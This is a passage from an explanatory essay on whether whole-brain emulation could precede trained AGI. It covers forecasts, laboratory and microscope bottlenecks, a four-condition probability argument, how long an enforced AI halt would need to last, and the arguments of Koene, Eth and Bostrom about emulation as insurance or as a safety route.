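|---|---|---|
| Schons: first human emulation | Late 2040s | Cheaper brain mapping, and success with small animals first |
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic and several extended trends |
| Hassabis: AGI | 2028–2029 | Personal judgement |
| AI researchers: machines better at every task | 2042 | A survey from late 2024 |
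| Forecasting Research Institute's experts: AGI | 2050 | A survey from spring 2026, with a strict definition |

If any of the middle three forecasts is right, trained AI will probably arrive first. If the last one is right, the two dates are close enough that emulation has a real chance of arriving first. But Schons's date is optimistic, and trained AI could take over most research long before it met the panel's definition. Slow progress in AI would also delay emulation, which needs AI to trace neurons.

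### What AGI could not hurry

If a company built AGI tomorrow and put it to work on emulation, software could trace neurons and plan experiments almost instantly. The memo that priced an emulation at $40,000 an hour also estimates how long the remaining work would take.

| Step | Time needed | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the rules by which neurons change | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature in a dish |
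| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Scanning a brain, running the copy, checking its behaviour and trying again |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Weeks of chemical treatment, then the number of microscopes |

Each step needs results from the one before, so together they take 7 to 20 months. The memo's author thinks six months might just be possible if everything worked the first time, but considers more than a year realistic. A careful team would also want to test the method on monkeys before cutting up a person's brain.

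Scanning the brain in a year would take about 16,000 fast microscopes, and doing it in three months would take 64,000. Factories currently make a few hundred research microscopes of this kind a year. Technicians or robots would also have to cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks and spend at least an hour and a half handling each one.

Greater intelligence might find some shortcuts. An AGI couldn't make neurons mature in an afternoon, but it could simulate their molecules instead of growing them. Simulation now costs at least 1,000 times as much per measurement, though better software could lower that cost. Scanning a living brain instead of a dead one looks much harder, because light scatters after about a millimetre of tissue and MRI is thousands of times too coarse.

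AGI could therefore shorten the wait for emulation from decades to perhaps one to three years, but trained AI would also improve during those years. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring emulation forward by only about nine days, because an AGI would soon redo most of the work.

### Four conditions at once

For emulated minds to come first and stay as they are, four things have to happen. Trained AI has to stall, or governments have to halt it, before it matches people (A). Somebody has to pay for emulation and make it work (B). Nobody can use the emulations to restart AI research (C), and nobody can successfully alter them (D). The chance of the whole scenario is

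P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B) × P(D, given A, B and C).

Every factor is at most 1, so an extra condition can't raise the product, and the product can't be higher than the smallest factor. Someone who finds each condition fairly plausible may still have to conclude that the whole scenario is unlikely.

The phrase "given A" matters because the conditions affect each other. Suppose trained AI stalled because researchers ran out of ideas. Companies would have a strong reason to set emulated researchers to work on finding new ones, so C would become less likely. If a law had stopped trained AI instead, the same authorities could also ban emulations from doing AI research and ban anyone from altering them, which would make C and D more likely. It might make B less likely, because voters frightened of one kind of artificial mind might not want to pay for another.

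Nobody has put credible numbers on all four conditions. The memo's author offers a rough guess about a related question, whether emulations could help make AI safe. The author gives a 10% chance that they would be useful for this in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that world politics would allow a halt on trained AI, or 1% for both. The guess doesn't cover whether the emulations would remain unaltered.

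### How long a halt would have to last

A long, enforced halt is the best case for emulation coming first, because it would satisfy the first condition on purpose and could help with the last two. Some people already want a pause for other reasons. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. AI Futures Project has also published proposals to slow American companies through regulation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wants a pause until AI is much easier to control and to protect from theft, according to thezvi. If that work went well, his pause might end long before the 2040s.

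If a halt has the same chance of collapsing every year and lasts *L* years on average, its chance of surviving for *T* years is e^(−*T*/*L*).

| Average length of such a halt | Chance it lasts 1 year | Chance it lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 82% | 2% |
| 20 years | 95% | 37% |
| 50 years | 98% | 67% |

The averages are only examples, but they show how much depends on when the halt begins. If governments stopped AI development just after somebody built AGI, and let that AGI work on biology, emulation might take only a year or two, but it would come after AGI. If they stopped AI development before AGI, people would have to finish the work with weaker tools, and the halt would have to last about 20 years even on Schons's optimistic schedule.

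A halt would also have to cover every country able to train advanced models. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, so an American halt would achieve little if the method already existed. Emulation would make inspections harder. One emulated mind would need about 20,000 chips, and inspectors outside the building couldn't easily tell whether those chips were running an emulation or training a model.

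### Why some people want to keep the route open

In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, the neuroscientist Randal Koene (2024) recommends emulation as insurance in case AI progress stalls. He starts from an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected the effective computing power behind AI, which counts better software as well as more chips, to grow tenfold about ten times in the 2020s. At its fastest, ordinary progress in chips brought one or one and a half tenfold increases in a decade. Much of the new growth can happen only once. A company can raise its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 billion, but hardly anyone could afford another thousandfold increase.

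If AGI needed twelve tenfold steps and progress later slowed to two steps per decade, the last two would take ten years. In that case, Koene expects that AI would need new ideas, many of which might have to come from studying the brain. Studying one region at a time might not be enough, because the brain combines several methods of learning. Koene wants to know how these methods work together.

Koene thought a few years would show whether scaling had stalled. Two and a half years later, AI was improving faster than before, so the insurance looks less necessary, though progress could still stall in the 2030s. The argument also supports only part of the scenario, because companies would use any new ideas from the brain to build better AI.

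Eth wants emulation to come first for safety reasons, and compares it with two other kinds of AGI: one built from scratch, which today's companies are attempting, and one that borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a particular person. Eth agrees with Bostrom that the brain-inspired kind would be the most dangerous of the three. It would be as messy as a brain, and so hard to control, but it might lack the compassion a copied person would have.

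Bostrom nevertheless leaned towards building AGI from the ground up first. That kind of AGI will eventually be the most powerful, so people must face its dangers sooner or later. If emulation came first, they would have to get through two dangerous transitions instead of one.

Eth replies that the first change would be fairly mild. Psychologists already know how to look for dangerous traits in people, and billions of human-level minds have lived on Earth without any one of them taking over. The emulations could then make the second change safer. If society copied thoughtful, ethical people and ran the copies much faster than normal, they would have more time to work out how to build AGI safely.

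This reply depends on emulations being fast and on choosing carefully whom to copy. Eth cites Hanson's estimate that emulations might think 1,000 times faster than people, but the first ones would probably be about five times faster at best. Eth also admits that competition would lead companies to choose profitable workers over ethical ones and could lead them to neglect safety. A project that failed halfway might even produce enough knowledge of the brain to build the kind of AGI that Eth fears most.

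Eth expects AGI built from the ground up to follow emulations, and wants the emulations to help build it. So neither Koene nor Eth argues for a world in which emulated minds stay as they are.

### Could trained AI stop near human level?

Trained AI might also stay close to human ability for a while, but something would have to stop its progress near that level, because developers can extend its methods, which they can't do with a copied brain. Its abilities are also uneven, so even if all progress stopped, it would be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

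High running costs would probably hold AGI back only briefly. The price of a given level of AI has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an AGI that cost 100 times a person's wage would cost the same as the person in less than two years. An emulation that started out equally expensive might need more than a decade of falling chip prices.

A shortage of computing power for research could last longer. If important discoveries require huge experiments, progress could slow soon after AI reaches human level, once companies can no longer afford larger experiments. Aschenbrenner's argument implies this would happen if AGI arrived just as spending stopped growing, but that timing would be a coincidence.

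A law could hold trained AI back, for example by limiting the computing power anyone may use to train a model. But training methods keep improving. If they became 2.5 times as efficient each year, as in Tadepalli's estimate, then after five years a developer could stay within the limit and train a model that would once have needed about 100 times as much computing power. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research on training methods. Enforcement would get harder each year, because developers would need fewer chips and could hide them more easily.

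A halt on training might not stop companies from using the models they already had. If the halt came after AI had reached roughly human level, companies could run millions of copies that never became more capable, much like the workers in Hanson's economy. The chips needed for one emulated mind could run more than 1,000 of these models. Even if the halt protected emulations from better AI, they would still have to compete with the existing models, so investors would have little reason to pay for an emulated accountant unless her clients wanted that particular person.
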